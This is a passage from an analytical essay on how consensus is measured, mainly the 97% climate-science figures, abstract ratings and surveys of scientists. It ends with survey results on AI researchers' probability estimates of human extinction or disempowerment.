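- highest possible agreement = (A + S) ÷ N
- distance between the two = S ÷ N

The lower bound is the whole-group figure and the upper bound is the no-objection figure. The gap between them equals the share with no position, which is 66.4% for Cook's abstracts and 68.8% for those of Lynas and colleagues. A larger sample doesn't narrow the gap if the same proportion of it states no position.

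Any figure inside the bounds depends on an assumption about how many of the silent agree. If a fraction q of them agree, total agreement is (A + qS) ÷ N. The whole-group rule sets q at 0, and the no-objection rule sets it at 1. The position-only rule sets q equal to the rate of agreement among those who took a position, which is 97.1% for Cook's abstracts.

This lets us calculate how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. Total agreement in Cook's data would fall below 90% only if fewer than 86% of the authors who stated no position accepted human causation, and below half only if fewer than 26% did. The first is conceivable if one knows nothing else about climate scientists, but the second would mean that authors who don't mention the cause have almost the opposite opinion from those who do.

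Dentelski and colleagues suggested that silence could hide disagreement because sceptical authors may tone down their abstracts to avoid annoying reviewers. They called this the "mellow abstract bias". To test it, they randomly chose 50 papers from two online collections of sceptical papers, read each one in full to confirm that it rejected human-caused warming, and had two people rate the abstracts using the method of Lynas and colleagues. When they averaged the two raters' scores, 54% would have counted as supporting the consensus. The figure ranged from 50% to 88% depending on how they combined the scores.

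They concluded that a substantial share of the silent papers might be sceptical. But that depends on what share of papers with silent abstracts are sceptical, and the test measured what share of sceptical papers have silent abstracts. If abstracts omit 54% of rejections, the four visible in the random sample imply about nine in total, and the no-objection figure falls only from 99.85% to 99.7%. If they omit 88%, the total is about 33 and the figure is still 98.8%. For the true figure to be near the lower bound, abstracts would have to omit more than 99% of rejections.

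These estimates may be unreliable because papers collected by sceptics may not be typical of sceptical papers, and the two raters gave the same score only 42% of the time. When the choice was just between sceptical and everything else, agreement was still only 62%. This is some evidence against the claim by Lynas and colleagues that the absence of rejection can be rated more objectively, although these 50 papers were probably much harder to classify than most.

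Narrowing the bounds requires more information about the papers with no stated position. In Cook's study, authors who rated their own papers could consider the full text, and they rated only 35.5% of those papers as having no position or being undecided. The bounds for the self-rated papers are 63% and 98%, a range about half as wide as the one for abstracts. Only a small minority of authors replied, however, so the two sets of papers are not strictly comparable.

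## Whether silence shows that a question is settled

Cook and colleagues did not think it strange that two thirds of their abstracts had no position. In *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* they argue that one should expect this when scientists agree. They took the idea from a 2007 book chapter by Oreskes, and the full argument goes roughly like this:

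1. Scientists mostly write about questions that are disputed or unanswered.
2. When nearly everyone in a field accepts a claim, they have no need to repeat it to each other.
3. Abstracts are short, so a claim that everyone accepts is one of the first things authors leave out.
4. If climate scientists agree that humans are causing warming, most of their abstracts will therefore not mention it.

Scientists plausibly stop stating a claim once they all agree on it. A surgeon who writes about a new heart valve, for example, does not begin by affirming that blood circulates. But silence alone does not show agreement, because it has other causes. No geologist in 1900 wrote about plate tectonics, because nobody had thought of it yet. Scientists also say little about claims they all reject, which is why geology abstracts today don't discuss whether the Earth is hollow.

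Cook has sometimes treated silence as evidence of consensus. His 2013 article only describes the silent abstracts as an expected result of consensus, but on a later page of Cook's website, Powell found the claim that the number of scientists who have stopped arguing about the cause of warming demonstrates the consensus. Showing that scientists have stopped arguing requires evidence that they once did. Silent abstracts can't provide it, because an abstract looks the same whether its author settled the question years ago or never considered it.

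### Signs that an argument has ended

In Cook's data, the share of abstracts with no position rose by 0.87 percentage points a year, give or take 0.28, between 1991 and 2011, or about 17 points in total. We would expect this if authors increasingly took the human role in warming for granted. Growing doubt should have made endorsements less common among the abstracts that took a position, but they became slightly more common.

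As more authors left the subject out, the whole-group figure fell by almost a percentage point a year, even though nearly every abstract with a position endorsed human-caused warming. Anyone following that figure would have wrongly thought the consensus was slowly weakening.

However, the rise could reflect a change in what people were studying. If more ecologists and engineers began to write about warming, the share of silent abstracts would go up without anyone changing their mind, because ecologists and engineers have less reason to discuss causes than atmospheric physicists do. Tol made a similar objection about the trend in endorsements, attributing it to a change in the composition of the literature. Tracing the trend within each topic would help distinguish the two explanations.

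The rise may not have lasted, either. If the share of abstracts stating no position had kept rising by 0.87 points a year, it would have reached about 75% by 2016, the middle of the period Lynas and colleagues covered. In their sample it was still roughly two thirds. They used a different search phrase and somewhat different rating rules, so the comparison is loose.

Another way to find out whether scientists have stopped arguing is to look at whom they cite. Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman developed a method for this in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010). As adams and Light explain in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes* (2015), the analyst collects the papers on a subject and links each one to the papers it cites. In a divided field, papers form clusters and mostly cite others in the same cluster. A statistic called modularity measures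 how strongly the network divides into clusters. If it falls and then stays low, the analyst concludes that the field has reached a consensus. When adams and Light applied the method to research on the children of same-sex couples, they found that a consensus had formed early this century, although a Supreme Court justice had recently spoken of "considerable disagreement" among sociologists.

Climate research followed what Shwed and Bearman call a spiral, in which scientists settle a question quickly and move on to new ones that the answer raises. Research on smoking in the 1950s kept returning to the same questions. Cook and colleagues cite Shwed and Bearman's network analysis as showing that a consensus on human-caused warming was forming in the early 1990s, when their set of abstracts begins. The network analysis is better evidence of consensus than the silent abstracts, because it doesn't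 depend on what authors chose to mention.

Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark objected that the method does not distinguish approving citations from hostile ones. Two camps that constantly attack each other also cite each other, which might make a divided field look united. Shwed and Bearman (2012), in *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, replied that the critics had misunderstood the role of the clusters, and that sorting citations by attitude would require the expert judgement that the method was meant to avoid. That explains why they did not sort the citations, but it doesn't entirely remove the worry. The shape of a network also can't show which answer the field settled on, so someone still has to read the papers.

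Oreskes had evidence of a consensus besides silence. By 2003 the National Academy of Sciences, the American Meteorological Society and the American Geophysical Union had all issued statements that supported a human role in warming. Oreskes thought it unlikely that the statements differed much from the views of the societies' members, but acknowledged that they might understate dissent, and read the 928 abstracts partly to check. She had rated the papers on past climates as neutral, and acknowledged that some of the scientists who wrote them might have chosen the subject because they doubted the consensus.

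### Plate tectonics in geology abstracts

Skuce, Cook and colleagues (2016), in *Does It Matter if the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming Is 97%*, applied the 2013 study's method to plate tectonics, a theory that hardly any scientist doubts. Geologists argued for decades about whether continents move, when they had almost no data on the age and nature of the ocean floor. Once they had the data and the theory explained it, nearly all geologists accepted the theory within a decade. If scientists stop mentioning what they have settled, recent geology abstracts should seldom endorse plate tectonics.

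According to Skeptical Science's *Remembering our dear friend Andy Skuce*, Skuce read the abstracts of 331 papers from two journals. All of them dated from 2015. He counted an abstract as an implicit endorsement if it referred uncritically to some part of the theory, such as sea-floor spreading or subduction (one plate sliding beneath another), or to ancient features such as the supercontinent Pangaea. The post on Skeptical Science that describes the study gives the results for each journal:

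| Journal | Abstracts | Implicit endorsement | No position |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Geology* | 265 | 65 (24.5%) | 200 (75.5%) |
| *Journal of the Geological Society* | 66 | 30 (45.5%) | 36 (54.5%) |
| Both | 331 | 95 (28.7%) | 236 (71.3%) |

None of the abstracts rejected plate tectonics and none explicitly endorsed it, but 29% endorsed it implicitly. Agreement is therefore 100% under the position-only rule and 29% under the whole-group rule, slightly less than the whole-group figure for human-caused warming. Skuce pointed out that treating silence as doubt would lead to the absurd conclusion that geologists do not widely accept plate tectonics.

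Scientists in a field can agree almost completely on a claim and still leave it out of most of their abstracts, so the 66% of climate abstracts with no position are not evidence of doubt among climate scientists.

The plate tectonics count does not prove that silence is evidence of agreement. Skuce and colleagues chose plate tectonics because they already knew that geologists accept it. To test whether silence indicates agreement, they would also have needed to count abstracts on questions that experts dispute and see whether fewer were silent. The difference might be small. Economists disagree about whether minimum wages reduce employment, yet most economics abstracts don't mention minimum wages. If 71% of abstracts are silent whether a field agrees or is divided, a silent abstract doesn't help us tell which kind of field it came from.

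An abstract in the *Journal of the Geological Society* was almost twice as likely to endorse plate tectonics as one in *Geology*, a gap that is unlikely to be chance. Geologists who publish in one journal surely don't accept the theory more than those who publish in the other. The most likely explanation is that the journals print papers on different subjects, in which case the rate of silence mostly reflects what the papers are about.

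Powell had done similar checks and drew a different conclusion. He read 500 recent articles on plate tectonics, 261 abstracts from the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology* and 100 articles on lunar craters. He found no direct endorsement or rejection of plate tectonics, Darwinian evolution or the impact of meteorites. He pointed out that the position-only rule would divide zero by zero for all three theories. He then looked at 283 articles on climate from *Environmental Research Letters*, which had published Cook's study, and found one that might count as an endorsement. He counted Cook's own study among those that took no position. Under the position-only rule, the one possible endorsement would produce a result of 100% agreement.

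Skuce avoided dividing by zero by counting implicit endorsements. Powell considers these impossible to tell apart from silence when a theory dominates its field. He goes too far, since a geologist who describes one plate sliding under another has clearly accepted that plates exist. But he has found a problem with the position-only rule. As scientists agree more firmly, fewer of them say so explicitly, and the result depends more on how raters interpret passing phrases.

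### Whether the count presumes its own result

Powell's broader complaint was that Cook had confused what scientists accept with what they put in writing. He argued that human-caused warming could not be the consensus if two thirds of the authors truly had no position on it, and that if it was the consensus, most of those authors must accept it. Either way, he thought Cook was wrong to leave them out. This overlooks a third possibility, which Cook's team had in mind, that nearly all the authors have a position but don't reveal it in their abstracts.

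Skuce also objected that Powell's reasoning is circular. *Ninety-Nine Percent?*, by Dentelski and colleagues, makes the same criticism of Lynas and colleagues, who defined consensus as a lack of objection to a prevailing position. The paper argues that a study meant to find out whether a position prevails cannot begin by assuming that it does.

The objection is sound, because the no-objection rule can show a consensus for a claim that nobody believes. For example, presumably none of Skuce's 331 abstracts denies that the Earth is hollow, so under the rule geologists would be unanimous that it is.

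Powell would probably answer that the rule applies only to a field's ruling theory, and that human-caused warming is obviously the ruling theory of climate science. He writes that we know this "from other evidence". If so, that evidence establishes the consensus, and the silent abstracts add nothing to it. Dentelski and colleagues take a similar view. They allow that an assumption of this kind can be legitimate if someone justifies it separately, and they accept that surveys of scientists make some degree of consensus plausible. But they object to presenting 99% as something that Lynas and colleagues had measured.

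Powell also makes a non-circular argument, that scientists who have evidence against a theory are very likely to publish it. If so, dissenters speak up more often than those who agree, and a literature with hardly any rejections has hardly any dissenters. Dentelski and colleagues propose a "mellow abstract bias" that would have the opposite effect, in which some climate authors leave out awkward remarks because they want to help a good cause. They compare it to the "good subject" effect in psychology, in which volunteers who want to help science behave as they think the experimenter would like.

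The two accounts could be true of different people. To choose between them, we need to know how often each side speaks.

### What the 50 sceptical papers can and cannot show

The test by Dentelski and colleagues measures this only for sceptical papers. Of the 50 papers, which came from lists on the websites NoTricksZone and Popular Technology, 54% had abstracts that scored 3 to 4 on Cook's scale, meaning they seemed to endorse human-caused warming implicitly or take no position.

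The two raters often disagreed about these abstracts. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.19. It fell to 0.11, too low to rule out chance, when the raters only had to separate sceptical abstracts from all others. They agreed on 62% of abstracts in that simpler task, but would have agreed on about 57% if each had applied the same labels equally often at random. The 54% is therefore imprecise, and the true share may be about half or much higher. Where the average of two scores fell halfway between levels, the team rounded it towards rejection, which if anything lowered the figure.

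Dentelski and colleagues picked papers already known to be sceptical. As they acknowledge, this means we cannot use the 54% figure to estimate how many silent papers are sceptical, even if the figure is perfectly reliable.

Two hypothetical fields each produce 10,000 papers, and in both, 54% of sceptical papers and 69% of accepting papers have silent abstracts. The first field has only 100 sceptical papers, which account for 54 of its 6,885 silent abstracts, or 0.8%. The second has 4,000 sceptical papers, which account for 2,160 of its 6,300 silent abstracts, or 34%. Someone who rated the abstracts of 50 sceptical papers from either field would expect 54% of them to be silent.

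Dentelski and colleagues also give a real example, a 2023 paper by Willie Soon and co-authors, several of them outspoken sceptics, on the urban heat island effect. They think this extra warmth of cities has distorted the temperature record, and they conclude in the abstract that scientists cannot yet say whether the warming since 1850 is mostly human-caused, mostly natural or a combination. Lynas's method would count this paper towards the consensus. That is a fair criticism of the method, but the abstract does address the cause of warming, and Cook's team would have counted it against agreement.

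They then looked for similar papers in Lynas's random sample of 3,000. Eighteen abstracts mentioned the urban heat island effect. One explicitly endorsed human-caused warming, four implicitly endorsed it, and 13 had no position. Readers can infer little about the authors from these counts, since city planners and public health researchers also write about hot cities. Reading those 13 papers in full would have been more informative than counting them.

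Dentelski and colleagues recommend reading a random sample of silent papers to find out what they contain. The sample would not have to be very large. If someone read 300 in full and found no rejections of human-caused warming, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of silent papers reject it. This would still not reveal the opinions that some authors kept out of their papers.

### Correcting for unequal speaking

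We can work out how much it matters if one side speaks less than the other. Suppose that A people agree with a claim and D people dissent. A fraction a of those who agree state their view, and a fraction d of the dissenters do. An observer then sees a × A people agreeing and d × D dissenting, so the observed odds of agreement are (a × A) ÷ (d × D). The true odds are A ÷ D. To get from one to the other:

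true odds of agreement = observed odds × (d ÷ a)

The true odds of agreement equal the observed odds multiplied by the share of dissenters who state their view, then divided by the share of agreers who state theirs. For example, suppose 900 scientists accept a claim and 100 reject it, and 30% of the first group and 15% of the second say so in print. We then see 270 against 15, which is about 95% agreement, or odds of 18 to 1. The dissenters spoke half as often, so we halve the odds to 9 to 1, which gives the true figure of 90%.

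Using the position-only rule means assuming that d and a are equal. The next table shows how three position-only figures change if d and a differ.

| Observed agreement | Dissenters speak twice as often | Equally often | Half as often | A quarter as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 98% | 97% | 94% | 89% |
| 80% | 89% | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| 40% | 57% | 40% | 25% | 14% |

A figure of 97% changes little, since about nine in ten still agree even if dissenters speak only a quarter as often as those who agree. The same adjustment reduces 80% to an even split and 40% to 14%. If dissenters speak more often, 40% can become a majority. The correction multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the starting figure, so a large reduction can still leave a large majority when the odds start at 32 to 1, but not when they start near 1 to 1. The change to the 97% figure matters more to someone interested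 in the minority, since a fall from 97% to 94% means there are twice as many dissenters as there seemed to be.

In Cook's data, 3,896 abstracts endorse human-caused warming and 118 reject or doubt it, a ratio of 33 to 1. If all the papers were in fact evenly split, authors who accept human-caused warming would have to be 33 times as likely as other authors to state their position, doing so in about 65% of their abstracts compared with 2%. Sceptical authors may be cautious about stating their views, but a gap that large is hard to believe.

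The 50-paper test gives a rough idea of how often a sceptical paper can be recognised from its abstract. If the rate is 46%, the 118 recognised in Cook's data imply about 257 in total, and agreement among all 11,944 papers is 98%. Sceptical papers would then be somewhat easier to recognise from their abstracts than accepting ones, as Powell expected. If the rate is only 12%, the lowest that Dentelski and colleagues obtained, there would be about 983 sceptical papers and agreement would be 92%.

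A difference of this size between the two sides is plausible. Cook's team rated James Hansen as taking a position in 16 of 22 abstracts and the sceptic Roy Spencer in one of six, so Spencer did so less than a quarter as often. Two scientists are too few to show how the other 29,000 authors behave, and sceptics as a group may well state a position more often than Spencer did, since most of the papers rejecting human-caused warming were about methods and basic climate science, where the cause of warming is more likely to come up.

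The correction also assumes that everyone who is silent has a view. Powell joked that a climate scientist with no position on human-caused warming would have to be a "Rip Van Winkle", and he was probably right that there are very few. But where many people have never thought about a question, as with AI researchers and human extinction, the correction gives only the split between supporters and opponents among those who have a view.

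## What climate scientists said when asked directly

An abstract can omit a position that the full paper states. In the second phase of *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, Cook's team therefore emailed 8,547 scientists and invited them to rate their own papers. The scientists were to use the same scale as the volunteers but judge the full text instead of the abstract. The team received 1,200 replies (14%). After removing papers that did not qualify, they had self-ratings from 1,189 scientists for 2,142 papers.

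| Position on human-caused warming | Volunteers, from the abstract | Authors, from the full paper |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses | 791 (36.9%) | 1,342 (62.7%) |
| No position or undecided | 1,339 (62.5%) | 761 (35.5%) |
| Rejects | 12 (0.6%) | 39 (1.8%) |

### What the silent abstracts concealed

Authors rated 53.8% of the papers whose abstracts stated no position, or about 720 of 1,339, as endorsing human-caused warming. The article does not give the number of rejections in this group, but it can't be more than 39, the total for all the papers. Even if all 39 were in this group, 95% of the papers in it that authors rated as taking a position (720 of 759) would endorse the claim.

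The actual figure is higher. Cook (2013), in *The Consensus Project self-rating data now available*, released anonymised ratings for all but six of the papers, and a reader, Tom Curtis, cross-tabulated them in a comment. By Curtis's count, the papers whose abstracts stated no position included 722 that their authors rated as endorsements and 20 that they rated as rejections, which is 97.3% agreement. Among papers whose abstracts took a position, the authors' ratings showed 96.9% agreement. The two rates are nearly equal, as the position-only rule assumes.

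This is good evidence for the rule, but it only covers papers that take a position somewhere in the text. Authors rated 45% of the papers whose abstracts stated no position as neutral throughout, so we still don't know what the people who wrote them think. The self-ratings also had no separate level for uncertain papers. An author who had called the cause of warming undecided would probably have rated the paper neutral, which would have excluded it from the calculation. Cook's team reported 97.2% agreement from self-ratings and 97.1% from abstracts, but only the abstract figure counts uncertain papers against agreement. Excluding them raises that figure to 98.0%, so the two results are slightly further apart than they look.

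Rejections were harder to spot in abstracts than endorsements were. The authors reported 1.7 times as many endorsements as the volunteers had found, but more than three times as many rejections. Dentelski and colleagues had suspected this kind of bias. Using the authors' ratings instead of the volunteers' cut the odds of agreement roughly in half, from 66 to 1 to 34 to 1, but lowered agreement only from 98.5% to 97.2%. The same correction would reduce the 98.0% for the full set of abstracts to about 96%. The size of the correction is a rough estimate because it is based on only 39 rejections.

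In Curtis's table, the volunteers had rated seven of the 39 rejecting papers as rejections, 20 as having no position and 12 as endorsements. Some of these differences must come from comparing an abstract with a full paper, but the volunteers also made mistakes. Curtis thought they were wrong to rate an abstract by the physicist Nir Shaviv as an explicit endorsement, because it attributed about 0.47°C of the past century's warming, more than half, to the sun and cosmic rays. Authors could be unreliable too. One disagreed with the volunteers only because he or she took the consensus to mean that humans had caused practically all the warming since 1900.

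Of 551 abstracts that the volunteers had rated as implicit endorsements, the authors rated 144 of the papers, about a quarter, as neutral. This partly supports Tol's doubts about implicit endorsements, but the volunteers missed far more endorsements than they wrongly counted, so their total was too low. Authors rated 71 of their own papers from the years that Oreskes covered and said that 69% endorsed human-caused warming, which is much closer to Oreskes's 75% than to the volunteers' 28%.

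The self-ratings also help answer the stricter question that Legates and colleagues asked. Authors rated about 226 papers as stating that humans are the main cause of warming and nine as stating that humans cause less than half of it. The volunteers had put only 18 of the abstracts in the first category. By their authors' ratings, then, about 96% of the papers that address the human share say humans are the main cause, leaving out any that called the share uncertain. But nobody checked whether the 226 papers actually say that humans cause most of the warming.

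These results come from the 14% of authors who replied. Their abstracts were fairly typical, since 36.9% endorsed human-caused warming and 0.6% rejected it, compared with 32.6% and 0.7% in the full set. The comparison can't show whether they differed from other authors in opinions their abstracts didn't reveal. Sceptics may have ignored an email from the founder of Skeptical Science, or they may have welcomed the chance to correct the record. Of the authors who reported a position, 96.4% endorsed human-caused warming. Assuming everyone else who received the email also had a view, the overall figure would fall below 90% only if fewer than about 89% of them agreed.

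### Surveys and their undecided respondents

Even the full text of a paper can omit a view its author firmly holds. Researchers can avoid this problem by surveying scientists about their opinions, but they must then decide how to treat people who answer "not sure".

Maggie Kendall Zimmerman surveyed Earth scientists in 2008 for a master's thesis, and published the main results with Peter Doran in 2009. *The Consensus on the Consensus* describes her full study. In 2014, Stenhouse, Maibach and colleagues published a survey of the American Meteorological Society, *Meteorologists' Views About Global Warming*, and Verheggen, Strengers and colleagues published an international survey, *Scientists' views about attribution of global warming*. Doran and Cook later helped repeat Zimmerman's survey for *Consensus revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021).

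| Survey | People invited | Replies | Claim about the cause of warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman, 2008 | 10,257 Earth scientists, mostly at US universities | 3,146 (31%) | Human activity is a significant contributing factor |
| Stenhouse and colleagues, 2011–12 | 7,062 members of the society | 1,854 (26%) | Human activity caused most of the warming of the past 150 years |
| Verheggen and colleagues, 2012 | About 6,550 people, mostly authors of climate papers | 1,868 (29%) | Greenhouse gases from human activity caused over half of the warming since the mid-20th century |
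| Myers and colleagues, 2019 | 10,929 Earth scientists at universities and research institutions | 2,780 (25%) | The Earth is warming mostly because of human activity |

More than two thirds of the people invited to each survey did not reply. Some of those who declined Zimmerman's invitation explained why by email, most often saying they did not feel qualified to answer. If the same was true of people who ignored the invitation, the survey missed many people with no developed opinion, and the respondents knew more about climate, on average, than everyone invited.

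Of the people who answered Zimmerman's question about human activity, 82% said yes, 6.7% said no and 11% were not sure. When Zimmerman asked the unsure respondents to explain, many said they believed humans were a factor but didn't know how significant, others thought the issue too complex for a simple answer, and some had not looked at the data closely enough. All of them are counted as not agreeing in the 82% figure, although those who believed humans were a factor accept a weaker version of the claim and those who had not looked closely enough at the data have no position.

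The survey first asked whether temperatures had risen, fallen or stayed about the same since before the 1800s. The 5.7% of respondents who answered "remained relatively constant" were not shown the question about human activity, so the 82% leaves them out. They are very unlikely to have thought that humans were causing warming, and including them lowers the figure to about 77%.

The same omission affects the survey's best-known figure, that 97.4% of climate scientists who publish mainly on climate change agree. The survey included 79 of these specialists, but the percentage is 75 out of 77 because it leaves out two who had said that temperatures were constant. With those two included, it is 95%. The 47% usually quoted for economic geologists, who study resources such as oil and metals, is 48 out of all 103, including those who did not see the question. Zimmerman's thesis reports 54.5%, which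 is 48 out of the 88 who did. Either denominator is reasonable, but using one for the specialists and the other for the economic geologists exaggerates the gap between them.

Stenhouse and colleagues handled undecided respondents better by asking them another question. In their first survey, 52% of respondents said that the warming of the past 150 years was mostly human-caused, and 10% said it was equally human and natural. Another 20% said that scientists do not yet know enough to say. The climate scientist Judith Curry put the 52% figure in the title of a blog post, *The 52% 'consensus'* (2013).

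About ten weeks after the survey, the team emailed the 375 people who had said too little was known. The team said this was a response "we don't know how to interpret" and asked whether human activity had contributed to the warming at all. Of the 270 who answered, roughly four in five said yes, and almost all the rest were unsure. If those who said yes are added to the people who had already called the warming mostly or equally human-caused, 73% thought humans had contributed.

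The follow-up question was about a weaker claim, so it did not change the 52%. But the answers showed that someone can call the human share of warming unknown and still be quite sure that humans are contributing. One extra question separated these people from those who doubted any human role, which no rule for counting the original answers could have done.

Six respondents also told the team that they would have answered differently if asked about the past 50 years, for which the evidence of human causation is much stronger. The survey may have been unrepresentative too. The team judged their respondents to be quite similar to those in a 2005 survey of the society's members, but 59% of their respondents were 50 or over, compared with 33% in 2005. This was partly because the team had excluded student members.

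Verheggen's survey shows how a harder question can lower apparent agreement. The first question asked what share of recent warming was due to greenhouse gases, and 22% answered "unknown", "I do not know" or "other". A later question asked the same people to describe the contribution in words, and only 4% gave such an answer. Among all respondents, agreement was 66% on the first question and 83% on the later one. Without those answers, it was about 84% and 86%.

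In *PBL survey shows strong scientific consensus that global warming is largely driven by greenhouse gases*, Verheggen (2015) argues that undetermined answers should be left out when calculating the consensus. Verheggen imagines asking scientists to choose a whole number between −200% and 200% for the greenhouse gas contribution. Nearly everyone would decline, so dividing by all respondents would give a consensus of a few percent, even though nobody's opinion had changed. The comments under the survey's first question support the explanation that people gave undetermined answers because the question was hard to answer. Of the 129 people who gave such an answer and commented, 100 said the question was difficult.

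The argument is persuasive for respondents who could not give a number. It is weaker for those who chose "unknown", because some of them may have meant that nobody knows, which should count against agreement. The published percentages do not separate them from respondents who did not know themselves.

Critics preferred lower figures than Verheggen's headline 90%, which covered respondents with more than ten climate publications who gave a definite answer. One blogger, Tom Fuller, argued for the 66%, and another, Fabius Maximus, got 43% to 47% by counting only people who also expressed high confidence in their answer. Asking for numbers also caused problems elsewhere in the survey. According to the background report by PBL (2015), the Dutch environmental assessment agency that ran the survey, only about 60% of the remaining respondents gave a range for future sea level rise, and some seem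 to have answered in metres instead of centimetres.

Myers and colleagues received 2,780 replies, and 2,548 people answered the main question. LSU's *How has scientific agreement on the anthropogenic nature of climate change evolved*, a university press release, reports 91.1% agreement among them. If all 232 people who didn't answer disagreed, the figure would be 83.5%, and if they all agreed, it would be 91.8%. Missing answers matter much less here than in the counts of abstracts, because most people who take a short survey answer its main question.

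The press release compares the 91.1% with 80% in the earlier survey, though Zimmerman's thesis gives 82% for that survey. Agreement rose even though the new question asked whether warming was "mostly" human-caused, not just whether humans were a significant factor, so opinion probably did move towards the consensus, although different people replied. Among economic geologists, agreement rose to 84.1%, from 54.5% of those who saw the question in the earlier survey. In Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger*, Cook describes the new figure as nearly double the earlier 47%, but that 47% counts economic geologists who never saw the question. Cook also gives fossil fuel employees as an example of economic geologists, although both surveys were sent to people at universities and research institutions.

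### Counting people who had signed statements

William Anderegg and colleagues produced another widely quoted 97% figure in 2010 without surveying anyone. They listed 1,372 people who had put their names to public statements about climate change, and sorted them by whether the statements supported or rejected the mainstream view. About 66% were on the mainstream side, as were 97% to 98% of the 200 people with the most climate publications.

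Everyone in this data set has a position, because it includes only people who took one in public. The 66% mostly depends on how many statements each side organised and how widely they circulated them, so it does not estimate opinion in any profession. The figure for the top 200 is more useful, since scientists who have published a lot on climate probably had opportunities to sign something on either side, but it still excludes prolific scientists who signed nothing. Signatures on statements about AI have the same problem.

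Verheggen's team recruited some respondents from a database that Anderegg had also used, and found 90% agreement among people with more than ten climate publications. This figure is only loosely comparable with Anderegg's, because the publication thresholds differ and the survey deliberately included about 200 people who had signed statements criticising mainstream climate science. These critics made up almost 5% of respondents, and about half had published on climate only outside peer-reviewed journals. Tol once listed a consensus of 7% from this survey, which was the level of agreement among these critics alone.

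Sceptics may be overrepresented in public statements but underrepresented in abstracts. In Verheggen's survey, respondents who thought the human influence on climate was insignificant reported the most media coverage of their views. When scientists rated their own papers, the abstract was less likely to show a paper's rejection of human-caused warming than its endorsement. Correcting for sceptics' underrepresentation in abstracts could therefore worsen an estimate if applied to media appearances or signatures.

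### Why agreement rose with expertise

In all four surveys, agreement was higher among people who knew more about climate. In Zimmerman's results, two things changed at once. The percentages in this table cover only those who saw the question.

| Group | Yes | No | Not sure | Yes, leaving out "not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic geologists | 54.5% | 20.5% | 25% | 73% |
| Meteorologists | 63.9% | 11% | 25% | 85% |
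| Climate scientists | 88.6% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 94% |
| Climate scientists who publish mostly on climate change | 97.4% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 99% |

Groups with more expertise had fewer undecided members, and those who had decided were also more likely to say that warming was mostly human-caused. In the survey of the American Meteorological Society, 35% of meteorologists and atmospheric scientists who did not publish gave that answer, compared with 78% of climate scientists who published mostly on climate. If we leave out everyone who was undecided about either the warming or its cause, the figures are 56% and 86%. The gap shrinks from 43 points to about 30, so undecided answers explain only around a third of it.

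The most obvious explanation is that specialists know the evidence better. A meteorologist can forecast next week's weather, and a geologist can look for copper, without knowing what has warmed the planet over several decades. Some unsure respondents told Zimmerman that they had not reviewed the data, which fits this explanation. So does the rise in agreement among meteorologists, from 64% in 2008 to 91% in 2019, as the evidence grew and more of it reached people outside climate research.

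But specialists differ from other scientists in more than what they know. People who think climate change is real and serious may be more likely to make a career of studying it. If journals also turned away sceptical papers, as Peiser alleged, defining expertise by publications would exclude some sceptics because of their views. Partly to answer that criticism, Zimmerman invited scientists regardless of what they had published. This reduces the problem for the 82% figure, but not for the 97.4% figure, which still depends on publications.

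Scientists' opinions also depend on things other than evidence. Stenhouse and colleagues tested several influences together and found that the best predictor of members' views was how many climate scientists they thought agreed. Political ideology came next, and expertise was a weaker predictor than either. The survey was taken only once, so it cannot show whether perceiving a consensus changes people's minds or whether people assume others share their opinion. Zimmerman's results suggest the second happens at least sometimes. Respondents who thought humans were a significant factor estimated on average that 84% of their fellow geoscientists agreed, while those who said no estimated 46%.

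When less expert respondents repeat what they believe the specialists think, their answers show how far a finding has spread but, as with papers by economists, add little independent evidence for it. A single percentage for the whole group can also change just because more geologists or more climate scientists replied. Reporting each level of expertise separately avoids this.

The definition of an expert should not depend on the person's opinion about the question, and researchers should check whether respondents meet it. Of the 267 people who told Zimmerman that most of their recent papers were about climate change, 24 had publication records that clearly contradicted this. Myers and colleagues also checked the publications of people who called themselves climate experts.

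Strict definitions of a specialist leave few people to count. Even if the 77 specialists behind the 97.4% were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 91% to nearly 100%. Myers and colleagues found 98.7% agreement among 153 confirmed experts, and 100% among those with at least 20 recent climate papers. The rise from 97.4% to 98.7% is well within the margin of error, so the two surveys do not show that agreement among specialists increased. Agreement was already too high in 2008 for a survey of this size to detect much change.

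## Surveys that ask AI researchers for a probability

The Earth scientists Zimmerman surveyed could answer "not sure" when asked what was warming the planet. The best-known surveys of AI researchers ask for a percentage instead, so almost every respondent records a position, whether or not they had one before.

AI Impacts, the group whose invitation Dietterich declined, ran these surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The latest published results were collected in October 2023. They appeared first in a preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), which made headlines that January. A journal published the final version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in October 2025. That same month Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2024 results were coming soon, but none seem to have appeared since. Figures quoted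 from the published results in late 2026 therefore reflect what researchers thought less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

### What AI Impacts asked

The team looked for everyone who published in 2022 at five large AI conferences or in one leading journal, and found 20,066 email addresses. About 1,600 no longer worked. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question.

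The survey asked everyone to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Near the end, each person also got one of three questions, chosen at random, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

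| What people estimated the chance of | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar, caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar, caused by human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
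| Extinction or similar, caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

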